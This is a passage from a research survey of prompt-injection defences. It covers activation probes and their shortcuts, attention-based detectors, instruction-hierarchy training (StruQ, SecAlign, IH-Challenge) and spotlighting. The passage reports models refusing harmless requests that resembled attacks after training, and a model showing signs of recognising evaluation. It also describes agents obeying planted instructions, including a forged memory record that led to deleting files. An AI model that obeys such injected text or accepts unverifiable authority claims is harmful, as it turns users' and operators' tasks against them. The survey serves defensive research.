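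The results for the Jacobian lens are harder to interpret than the others because its score came partly from the first 20 tokens of the response. A model that resists an attack often begins by remarking on it. The lens could then detect "injection" because the model was about to mention one, which would raise its score on failed attacks even if the model had not recognised the injection before it began responding.

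The choice of attacks also affects the comparison. The researchers strengthened some failed attacks by adding text that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that then succeeded. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, or 41%, so a detector could have identified many successes from the added text. On Qwen they make up only 7% of successes, but Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about as large as on Gemma, so the added text probably isn't the main reason for its results.

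The methods were also tested outside the conditions they were designed for. PIShield was given the task and the external content together, and the exposure probe, which was trained on agents' runs in AgentDojo, was used to score single prompts. The models answered without written reasoning. Jia and colleagues found that when models answer this way, the outcome is mostly settled once the model has read the injection, so readings taken before the response may predict the outcome less well in agents that reason first.

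### What the two explanations make of the split

On the perception account, attacks succeed when the model fails to register that something is wrong. PIShield's scores fit this account, because successful attacks scored closer to harmless prompts than failed attacks did. The model must have registered the injected instruction, since it carried it out, but the low scores could mean that it took the instruction to be part of its assigned task. The higher Systemness of the text in successful attacks also supports this reading.

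In many successful attacks, the activations contained clear signs of an injection and the model obeyed it anyway, which can be read as evidence for the authority account. PIShield ranked a successful attack above a harmless prompt 82% of the time on Gemma, and the exposure probe did so 86% to 87% of the time on the two models. On this reading, Attention Tracker shows the model giving the planted text weight that the text should not have.

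Neither argument is decisive, because none of these signals shows which source the model assigns to an instruction. Attention Tracker gives especially little reason to favor either account. A model has to draw information from an instruction to follow it, whether it attributes the instruction to the user or correctly attributes it to a webpage, so both accounts predict high attention to the planted text in successful attacks.

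The simplest reading of PIShield's results is that a model tends to resist the attacks it recognises, which would favour the perception account because better recognition would then prevent attacks. But the same pattern could appear if the attacks that fail are just the blatant ones. Several of the published examples of failed attacks are demands for the hidden system prompt or an unrestricted mode, which a safety-trained model would probably refuse to anyone. Such attacks are easy for a probe to detect and easy for a model to refuse, but the refusal need not result from whatever the probe detects. This is close to what Ye and colleagues call attack memorisation.

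Another detector may show the opposite pattern. *BASIS*, which has separate probes for the presence of an injection and for a breach, detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that, among the attacks, the same presence score predicted which ones succeeded with an AUROC of 0.707. Taken at face value, an AUROC above 0.5 means that attacks with higher presence scores were more likely to succeed. A probe trained on breaches reached 0.953. Whether recognising an injection is associated with resisting it therefore seems to depend on the attacks and on how the probe was trained.

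### Finding the influential text and then checking its source

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses attention to find the passage that led to a tool call, then looks up who supplied that passage, so the model doesn't have to judge authority. The system, AttnLocate, averages the attention between the words of the tool call and the outside content, giving most weight to layers about two-thirds of the way through the model. A small neural network then marks the beginning and end of the passage that seems to have guided the call. If it finds none, the call goes ahead.

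The software around the agent already records which tool or website supplied each stretch of text. AttnLocate compares that supplier's authority with the minimum required for the action:

block the call if authority(supplier) < authority required

Across ten agent configurations, the system caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of authorised ones. An operator can change how much authority a supplier has without retraining the detector, which suits cases where the right answer depends on what the user has permitted. However, someone still has to write the policy, and a policy about suppliers can't distinguish between two requests from the same supplier.

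AttnLocate shows how much a detector can achieve without settling the dispute between the perception and authority explanations. It takes its information about influence from the model's attention and its information about source from the software. It would block the same upload whether the model had mistaken the request for its user's or had knowingly deferred to a webpage.

### Probes that learn the dataset

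A detector can also score well for reasons unrelated to injections. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and trained linear probes on models' activations. Six of the datasets in the main evaluation contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. It might, for example, label anything formatted like a corporate email as harmless.

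Researchers usually train a probe on part of every dataset and test it on the rest, so the training data includes text from every source. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method gave an AUROC of 0.996. The figure fell to 0.912 when Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

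To find the shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after removing dataset i from the training data:

r_j = the smallest value of w_j(without i) / w_j, over all datasets i

A value near 1 means the feature remains useful whichever dataset is left out, while a value near or below zero means its usefulness depended on one dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, and standard methods for removing them did not eliminate the gap.

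An AUROC of 0.912 is far above chance, and Fomin's probes did better on indirect attacks than filters that read only the text. Shortcuts inflated these results but don't account for all of them. The exposure probes may also have relied partly on shortcuts. Dong and colleagues' strictest test, which gave AUROCs of at least 0.934, used only AgentDojo. In the five-method comparison, exposure probes trained on AgentDojo and applied to other prompts scored 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. The models and prompt format also differed, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the change of dataset.

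### Probes that learn length or the look of a banner

In a smaller but more detailed study, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text, on 80 recorded web tasks. They added injections as visible banners, text in the page's underlying structure, or text in a tool's result. A linear probe detected the banners with an AUROC of 0.998.

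They then replaced each malicious banner with one of the same size, colour, font and position but different content:

| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected gibberish as well as attacks and could not distinguish between them. It had mostly learned to detect the presence of a banner with text on it. It ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions more often than not, so the content may have had some effect, but the test included only 20 cases and five different harmless instructions.

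The probes for injected text scored 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier with no access to the model scored 1.000 on both, using only the step number, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and the change in prompt length from the clean version. This only partly undermines the probes, because the change is zero by definition for the clean version and a real monitor would not know it. The probes also did much worse than the classifier, so they can't have been measuring length precisely. But they usually ranked harmless inserted text of roughly similar length above the malicious text, which is hard to explain if they had learned what an injection is.

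These controls matter more for the authority account than for the perception account, because the authority account depends on showing that a model's internal states register an injection even when the model obeys it. A probe that only detects added text would give a positive result in every successful attack, which would look like evidence that the model recognized the injection but didn't act on that recognition. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* found the same kind of error in ordinary conversations, which is a further reason to require matched harmless examples.

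Training a probe on wrong actions avoids the problem of labelling the mere presence of an injection, but such a probe may fail under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on runs without attacks to recognise incorrect tool calls. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 without attacks and 0.702 with ordinary injections, but 0.431, worse than guessing, in a condition called system override. In that condition, the model's uncertainty about the words of its own tool call predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.758. System override was the only condition in which the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

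### A claim of recognition that was later withdrawn

The first version of Leong's *Recognition Without Enforcement* (2026), from August, reported what looked like a very clear authority failure. An agent that managed files had a tool for deleting all of them. Its memory contained one record with an instruction to preserve the files and another, planted record with a claim of special authority and an instruction to delete them. Leong asked models to analyse the record before acting. GPT-4.1-mini was scored as detecting the false authority in 98.7% of trials, and it issued the delete command in 99.3%.

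In October, Leong repeated the experiment and kept the full responses. GPT-4.1-mini again issued the command in all 150 trials, and the original measure, which searched for phrases associated with fabrication, again counted a detection in all 150. In 149 responses, the model had repeated such phrases from the question but negated them, for example by writing that there was no indication of a fabricated claim. Two other models judged the responses, and there was none that both classified as treating the claim as false. GPT-4.1-mini had examined the record, found it plausible and acted on it.

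The corrected result changes which explanation the experiment supports. A model that believes a false claim of authority is mistaken or deceived about the source, and has not knowingly obeyed an impostor. Across the ten models in the repeat, 182 of 1,500 trials ended in a delete command, and both judges found stated suspicion in only six of those.

Leong also ran a new version with different planted records and two wordings of the request for analysis. With the first wording, GPT-4.1-mini expressed suspicion in 141 of 150 trials and issued the command in six, never doing both. With the second, which was longer and ended by telling the model to proceed, it issued the command every time and never expressed suspicion. Across all models and both wordings, both judges recognised suspicion alongside 25 of 509 delete commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued 18 of these 25, and a third judge's reading was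 that in all 18 the model had said the record was forged. So authority failures of this kind do seem to happen, but they were rare in these tests.

Even the expressions of suspicion are uncertain evidence of recognition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also expressed suspicion about a neutral maintenance note in all 150 trials when asked to analyse it. Six of the ten models obeyed a colleague's casual request, which didn't invoke rank, more often than the record claiming authority. The casual request gave a reason for the deletion, so the comparison isn't exact, but a claim of special authority may make some models less likely to comply.

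Leong's evidence from inside the models had a similar weakness. Linear probes on four open models identified the format of a text's source, such as system, user or memory, with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. But they could already do so at layer 0, where activations contain little beyond the identity of each token. A probe can succeed there just by detecting the role markers. Leong acknowledged this in the first version but still presented the result as part of a gap between recognition and action.

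A stricter test on two of the models varied who an instruction was attributed to while controlling for its position, quotation marks and role tags. The probes still separated users from retrieved material with at least 95% accuracy. However, they just as easily separated two wordings that attributed an instruction to the same source, and they did no better than about chance when the grammatical form changed, so they were evidently detecting the wording of the attribution. The models may still have a more general representation of source that these probes did not find.

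Steering along the source-format direction changed none of 1,895 trials on seven models. The test was too weak to show that models ignore information about source when they act. The scoring checked only whether the tool's name appeared in the output, so it could have missed a refusal that named the tool. Leong also tried directions that should have changed the models' behaviour. These had an effect on only two of the seven models, where they mostly removed the wording of refusals while the models still declined.

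Leong proposes moving the decision outside the model. In a prototype, software checks a cryptographic signature to establish where a message came from, and separately checks whether the agent has permission for each tool call. The prototype rejected every forged, altered, repeated or unsigned request in 900 test cases. A correct signature check should do this by design, so the tests are better evidence that the software worked as intended than that it can withstand a determined attacker. A separate set of 473 adaptive attacks exposed an error in how the prototype handled timestamps, which Leong fixed.

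The checks also do not prevent the misuse of valid permissions. A signature can show that a message came from an authorised user or program, but not that the user would want the resulting action. Leong found that authenticated messages could still lead an agent to request privileged actions unless separate limits on its permissions ruled them out.

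## What training models to rank their instructions changes

Since 2024, developers have trained models to follow the instruction hierarchy, and attacks from fixed sets now succeed much less often. Lower success rates alone don't show whether a model has learned to tell speakers apart, to rank them or just to recognise attacks. What training encourages it to learn depends on the training examples and on the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

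### The first hierarchy training

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models are vulnerable because they often give a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users or strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To fix this, they trained a model on examples in which it should follow some lower-ranking instructions and ignore others.

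"The Instruction Hierarchy" calls a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranking ones. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so. A misaligned instruction opposes the higher-ranking ones or is unrelated to them, such as asking the same bot to explain a physics equation. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and otherwise refuse.

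To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the target model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned examples, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction.

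*The Instruction Hierarchy* treats every instruction in a search result as misaligned. Its training data includes search results with injections written by an attacker model, which was trained to confuse the target model. The original answer remains the correct one. This simplification leaves no room for a user to delegate authority to a webpage.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. They reported that robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Stating the hierarchy in the system message without training helped much less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

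Wallace and colleagues took the model's results on kinds of attack left out of training as a sign that it had internalised the hierarchy. But the attacks in their data always came from the lower-ranking source, so a model that resisted attack-like text whatever its source would have done equally well in training.

### Reserved markers and ordinary instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines training with delimiters that outsiders cannot write. An application submits its instruction and data separately, and software joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens. The software also deletes anything in the data that would produce those tokens.

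The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on inputs in this format. Half of the examples were unchanged. Where the others included data, the researchers added a second instruction to it, taken at random from elsewhere in the same dataset, and sometimes surrounded it with imitation delimiters. The correct response still answered only the original instruction:

loss = −log p(y_w | x)

Here x is the whole input, y_w is the correct response and p is the probability the model assigns to that response. The added instructions were ordinary requests, so the model could not learn to reject them by detecting hostile wording. It could still learn to reject any second instruction, whoever wrote it.

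After this training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, although the best had succeeded 96% of the time on the undefended models. The models remained about as useful as before. Attacks that a program had optimised for each input were much harder to stop. The strongest succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended Llama-7B and 58% of the time after training.

One test suggests that the trained models had learned something about roles. Imitation delimiters that differed slightly from the real ones worked 61% to 93% of the time on undefended models, but at most 1% of the time on trained ones. According to Chen and colleagues, real delimiters in the data would still work if the software did not remove them. The trained models therefore seem to have used the real delimiters, which are reserved tokens, to decide which text to obey. However, nearly all of the tests used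 the same harmless phrase as the target output.

### Training against the wrong response

StruQ's loss rewards the correct response but doesn't directly penalise the wrong one. A model can produce so many responses that making one more likely may do little to make another unlikely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore also trains the model to avoid the response that follows the planted instruction. Each planted instruction comes from another training example that already has an answer, so software can assemble the data without human labelling.

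SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to train models on human preferences:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the correct response and away from the wrong one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how quickly the loss falls as Δ grows. At the start Δ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If Δ reaches 50, the loss is below 0.01, and the model has little left to gain from that example.

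The strongest optimised attack on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%.

This loss has no term for who is speaking, so a model can reduce it by separating the speakers more clearly, by ranking them better, or by ignoring any instruction near the end of the data. This may help explain the side effects described earlier, in which SecAlign models dropped instructions they should have processed as data and sent replies when the user had asked only for a summary.

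Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, extended this approach to five levels: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and tool output. Five levels give ten possible pairs, and Bolliger and Jäger consider some violations worse than others. They therefore require a larger shift, Δ, for the more serious ones:

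loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ(i, j))

δ(i, j) = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The levels run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. When two levels conflict, i is the one the model should obey and j is the other. δ is 4.8 when a webpage contradicts the platform's policies, but only 0.3, the lowest of the ten values, when it contradicts the user's request. This scheme therefore puts the least weight on the conflict in an ordinary indirect injection.

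Compared with standard preference optimisation, training Llama-3.1-8B with this method made it follow the right level more often, on average across the ten pairs, and refuse harmless requests half as often. The training included about 2,000 examples, with δ set to zero, in which the lower-ranking instruction was harmless and the model should follow it.

### OpenAI's IH-Challenge

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent OpenAI training data that is meant to avoid three problems. A model may break the hierarchy just because its task is too hard, and it can score well by learning to fool another model that grades it or by refusing everything to avoid violations. The data therefore uses simple tasks that a program can grade, including some in which refusing counts as a failure.

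Each task has a higher-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message and a short Python program that checks the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", write valid JSON (a standard data format) or never reveal a PIN. Harder tasks combine two to six such rules, or require the model to find something in a message and report it in an exact format. The tasks that penalise refusal contain harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden.

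During training, an attacker model fills the slot. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, reads the program's result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then responds several times to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the passing responses more likely. As that model improves, the attacker has to find better messages.

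Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy by narrowing down the set of acceptable responses. They start with B_0, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from system to tool. C_i is the set of responses that satisfy role i:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if any responses remain

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

Taken literally, this rule would let the planted request in the running example succeed. A model can summarise the page and also upload the password file, so the user's request and the planted one don't conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this problem by giving tool output no authority of its own, and Kariyappa and Suh avoid it by counting anything beyond what the user authorised as a conflict. The problem hardly arises in the training tasks, because the attacker there is trying to make the model break an explicit rule. Training on these tasks therefore teaches a model to keep following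 explicit rules when attacked, but it is less clear that it teaches the model to stay within the scope of a request.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks. The table shows some of the results, with higher scores better throughout.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction against user's | 84% | 95% |
| Developer's instruction against user's | 83% | 95% |
| System instruction against developer's | 86% | 86% |
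| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

After training, average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training tasks were mostly about wording, formats and secrets, so memorised injections are unlikely to explain the rise from 44% to 100% on the injection test. However, that test used a fixed set of attacks, and people who could revise their attacks still found weaknesses.

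In that trial, 127 paid testers attacked the model and kept refining their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked the responses. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low but kept rising, and the check slowed the rise without stopping it.

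The tasks that penalise refusal were essential to keeping the model useful, but a developer who measured only robustness to attacks would have left them out. When the researchers removed them, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. On a separate set of safety conversations, helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

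### Learning roles or learning patterns

None of these results establishes that trained models tell speakers apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training may teach a model either to distinguish messages by role and respond accordingly, or to respond to certain patterns in a certain way, whichever role contains them. They point out that ordinary tests cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, because the hostile text is always in the lower-ranking role in both training and testing.

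In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' data. Each test combined a system prompt telling the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, with a user message making such a request. The researchers then added the same instruction to lift the restriction either to the user's message or to the end of the system prompt. The developer, who writes the system prompt, has the right to lift the restriction, but the user does not.

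| Model | Refusals, instruction from user | Refusals, instruction in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model made some distinction between the two roles, and training almost removed it. Testing only the user's message would not have shown this, because both models almost always refused in that case. The result supports the second hypothesis, but it comes from only about 50 cases, a reconstruction of OpenAI's method, and an unusual kind of system prompt that imposes a restriction and then lifts it.

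The researchers next trained models on data that contained no attacks. In each example, the user's text could be read as either an instruction or material for the system's task. For instance, if the task is to classify questions and the user asks what would happen if humans lived forever, the right response is the label "Hypothetical". The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 such examples, then tested it on real attacks, which it could not have memorised.

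The trained model did much better than before, but partly by using shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's responses hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. The researchers added swapped examples to the training data so that the kind of task no longer indicated the role. The table shows how often the model resisted each set of attacks.

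| Attacks | Untrained | Original examples | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarising | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking the task | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The improved model had a second shortcut: it gave special weight to whatever came first in the input. When the researchers inserted a harmless general statement before the main system instruction, the model's success on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Success fell much less when the same statement came after the instruction. The instruction also had less effect the further it appeared to be from the start, whether the researchers inserted blank tokens or changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. This matches the finding by Ye and colleagues that gpt-oss-20b identifies system text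 largely by its position.

These shortcuts amount to a perception failure that survives training. The model follows what it treats as the system's text but identifies that text by the wrong cues. The training on competing tasks by Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, described earlier, should prevent the first shortcut but not the second, because the system message always came first in that training.

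### Widening the gap between roles

Wang and colleagues doubted that developers could find and remove every shortcut by adding examples. They suspected that models rely on shortcuts because the usual signal, a few delimiter tokens, is too weak, so they added a stronger signal to every token.

A language model receives a position number for each token. Normally the numbers run on without a break, so if the last system token is number k, the first user token is k + 1. The researchers changed this to

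first user position = k + 1 + d

with d set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stayed the same, and the model was fine-tuned with the gap in place. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the original examples:

| Attacks | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarising | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
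| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking the task | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also reduced the damage from text inserted before the main instruction, and performance on ordinary requests stayed about the same. Training the delimiter tokens had little effect.

The change added no rule about whom to obey and no new examples, so the improvement is good evidence that poor separation of roles was part of the problem. A preference for nearby text can't explain the improvement, because the gap makes the system prompt seem further from the response. But resistance to hijacking remained low on both models. The experiments also used small models and only two roles, and the user's text was always data. They therefore don't show how well the method would work for an agent that has to obey its user and distrust a webpage.

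### Trained models under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised most of these rates above 90%. Against StruQ, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, a later and larger version of SecAlign, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo but 96% of the attacks found by an automated search.

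Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, as researchers had already found with image classifiers. Memorising the attacks would explain this result, but the result doesn't prove that models memorised them. A model that identified every source correctly but ranked them only weakly could also end up following a persistent attacker's instructions.

Most of the attacks on StruQ made the planted text resemble system-level instructions. StruQ's design keeps its reserved delimiters out of the data, so in principle the model could reliably tell that the text was only data. The attacks succeeded anyway, which suggests that the way the text sounded outweighed the delimiters, as Ye and colleagues would predict. The model may instead have registered the delimiters but deferred to the text's authoritative tone, and the attack success rate cannot rule this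 out.

Nasr and colleagues add that adversarial training gave image classifiers meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised as the model learned. IH-Challenge follows this principle by using an attacker model, which may be why its gains partly held up against human attackers. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, since the tasks, models and attackers all differed.

### When more attacks give a weaker defence

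In November 2026, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and used the successful attacks to train the target models. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of tasks and collected 7,132 attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

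They then attacked the trained agents in three new ways on 40 other tasks. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates and the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama-8B 40.2%.

| Model and training method | Hijacked, smaller set | Hijacked, larger set | Tasks completed, smaller set | Tasks completed, larger set |
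|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

The larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But three of the four differences are only one or two tasks out of 40, and the largest is 19 tasks against 11. The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it does not show that training made agents easier to hijack than no training would have. According to Zorz, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

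After supervised training, the Llama-8B agent had low hijacking rates of 15% and 20%, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Much of its apparent resistance could come from completing fewer tasks of any kind, including injected ones.

He and colleagues suggest that the larger collection was weaker because it repeated a few strategies in different words. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, reduced the descriptions to recurring strategies, and had another model judge how well those strategies explained attacks from a new source. The score runs from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stagnated or fell. Both tools were designed to encourage variety, but they measured it by differences in text, which rewording alone can produce.

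The researchers then rewarded their own attack tool for finding new strategies:

reward = success × (1 − explained)

"Success" is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise, and "explained" is the score for how fully known strategies account for the attack. This tool's final score was about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. Against agents trained on its attacks, attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even when they could revise each attempt about 250 times. After this training, Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The training method changed too, so the variety of attacks may not account for all of the improvement.

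If training taught an agent to identify tool output and ignore commands in it, training on a few kinds of attack should be enough, because they all arrive in tool output. Training apparently has to cover many strategies, which suggests that agents learn to resist each one separately. They would then be memorising strategies rather than phrases. The improved agents may also have learned something else. As Zorz describes it, their training teaches them to check whether each action serves the user's request, which they can do without identifying who asked for the action.

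### Attack rates in recent models

Developers' own tests show that recent models are harder to hijack. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, gives success rates for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in those versions.

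OpenAI's results depend more on how the injection arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection but higher rates for attacks through tools and external content. Both companies have since released newer models.

These rates depend on whether the tester counts single attempts or whole tasks. In the human tests of IH-Challenge, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded against the trained model, but testers eventually succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. A rate of 0.41% is therefore much more reassuring if it refers to whole scenarios than to single attempts.

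A low attack success rate can also have causes unrelated to resistance. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut its runs short. Attacks can also disrupt an agent's work without achieving the attacker's goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 8.4%, but attacks reduced the share of user tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%.

Low attack success rates under adaptive attack suggest that a model has not just memorised a fixed list of attacks, since it would then fail once the attacker changed them. But a falling rate could come from clearer perception of roles, a firmer ranking of them, wider coverage of attack strategies, greater caution or filters outside the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures in its alignment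 tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and cited signs that the model knew it was being evaluated as one reason for caution.

The weaknesses that remain may be more informative than the overall rate. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is accepting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A model can make this mistake even when it knows who is speaking and what rank they hold, which is the difficulty Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

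A more direct check would repeat Wang and colleagues' first experiment on current models, placing the same instruction in a role that is allowed to give it and in one that isn't. Fisher's small trial with Claude Opus 5, described earlier, came close to this, and the model responded to the role, not just the wording.

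## What marking untrusted text changes

If an agent obeys a webpage because it can't tell which words came from the page, making the source unmistakable should stop it from obeying. Marking untrusted text therefore tests the perception account as well as serving as a defence. But the test is valid only if the mark changes nothing except how well the model can identify the source, and most marks change more than that.

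### Marks written into the text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways of altering untrusted text before the model reads it. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding rewrites the passage in a code such as Base64, which turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In each case the system prompt explains the alteration. A harmless sentence would reach the model like this:

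| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | `The shop opens at nine.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The shop opens at nine.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^shop^opens^at^nine.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIHNob3Agb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4=` |

They tested the method on 1,000 documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword, using OpenAI models that are long out of date. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A rule in the system prompt against obeying the document made almost no difference. Combining the rule with delimiters around the document roughly halved the rate, while datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. In question answering, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

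Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply, though GPT-4 could handle encoded text on most of the tests. Spotlighting has stayed in use, and Microsoft (2025) lists it among its preventative defences.

The weak effect of the rule by itself is some evidence for a perception failure. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had correctly identified the document but given it too much authority, a rule against obeying the document should have helped. The rule helped only once marks showed where it applied. However, Hines and colleagues never tested marks without the rule, and the datamarking prompt repeated the rule while explaining the symbol. They also write that they "lack a clear understanding of why spotlighting actually helps".

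A side experiment by Hines and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. Without marking the untrusted text, they cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 5% by including in the prompt an example of a planted instruction and the right response to it. So the model could pick out the planted text once it had been shown what to do about it. But they distrust the result because the example resembled the test attacks.

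Marks may also work by making the text harder to read. Encoding's near-zero attack success rates come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which decoded text poorly and so may not have read the injected commands well enough to follow them. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* also found that Base64 lowers performance on some tasks, and proposes combining several encodings to limit the loss.

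Datamarking could have a subtler effect of the same kind. Replacing the spaces with a marker changes how the text divides into tokens, so a planted command no longer has the tokens that commands usually have. The model may then be less likely to follow the command without being any better at identifying who wrote it.

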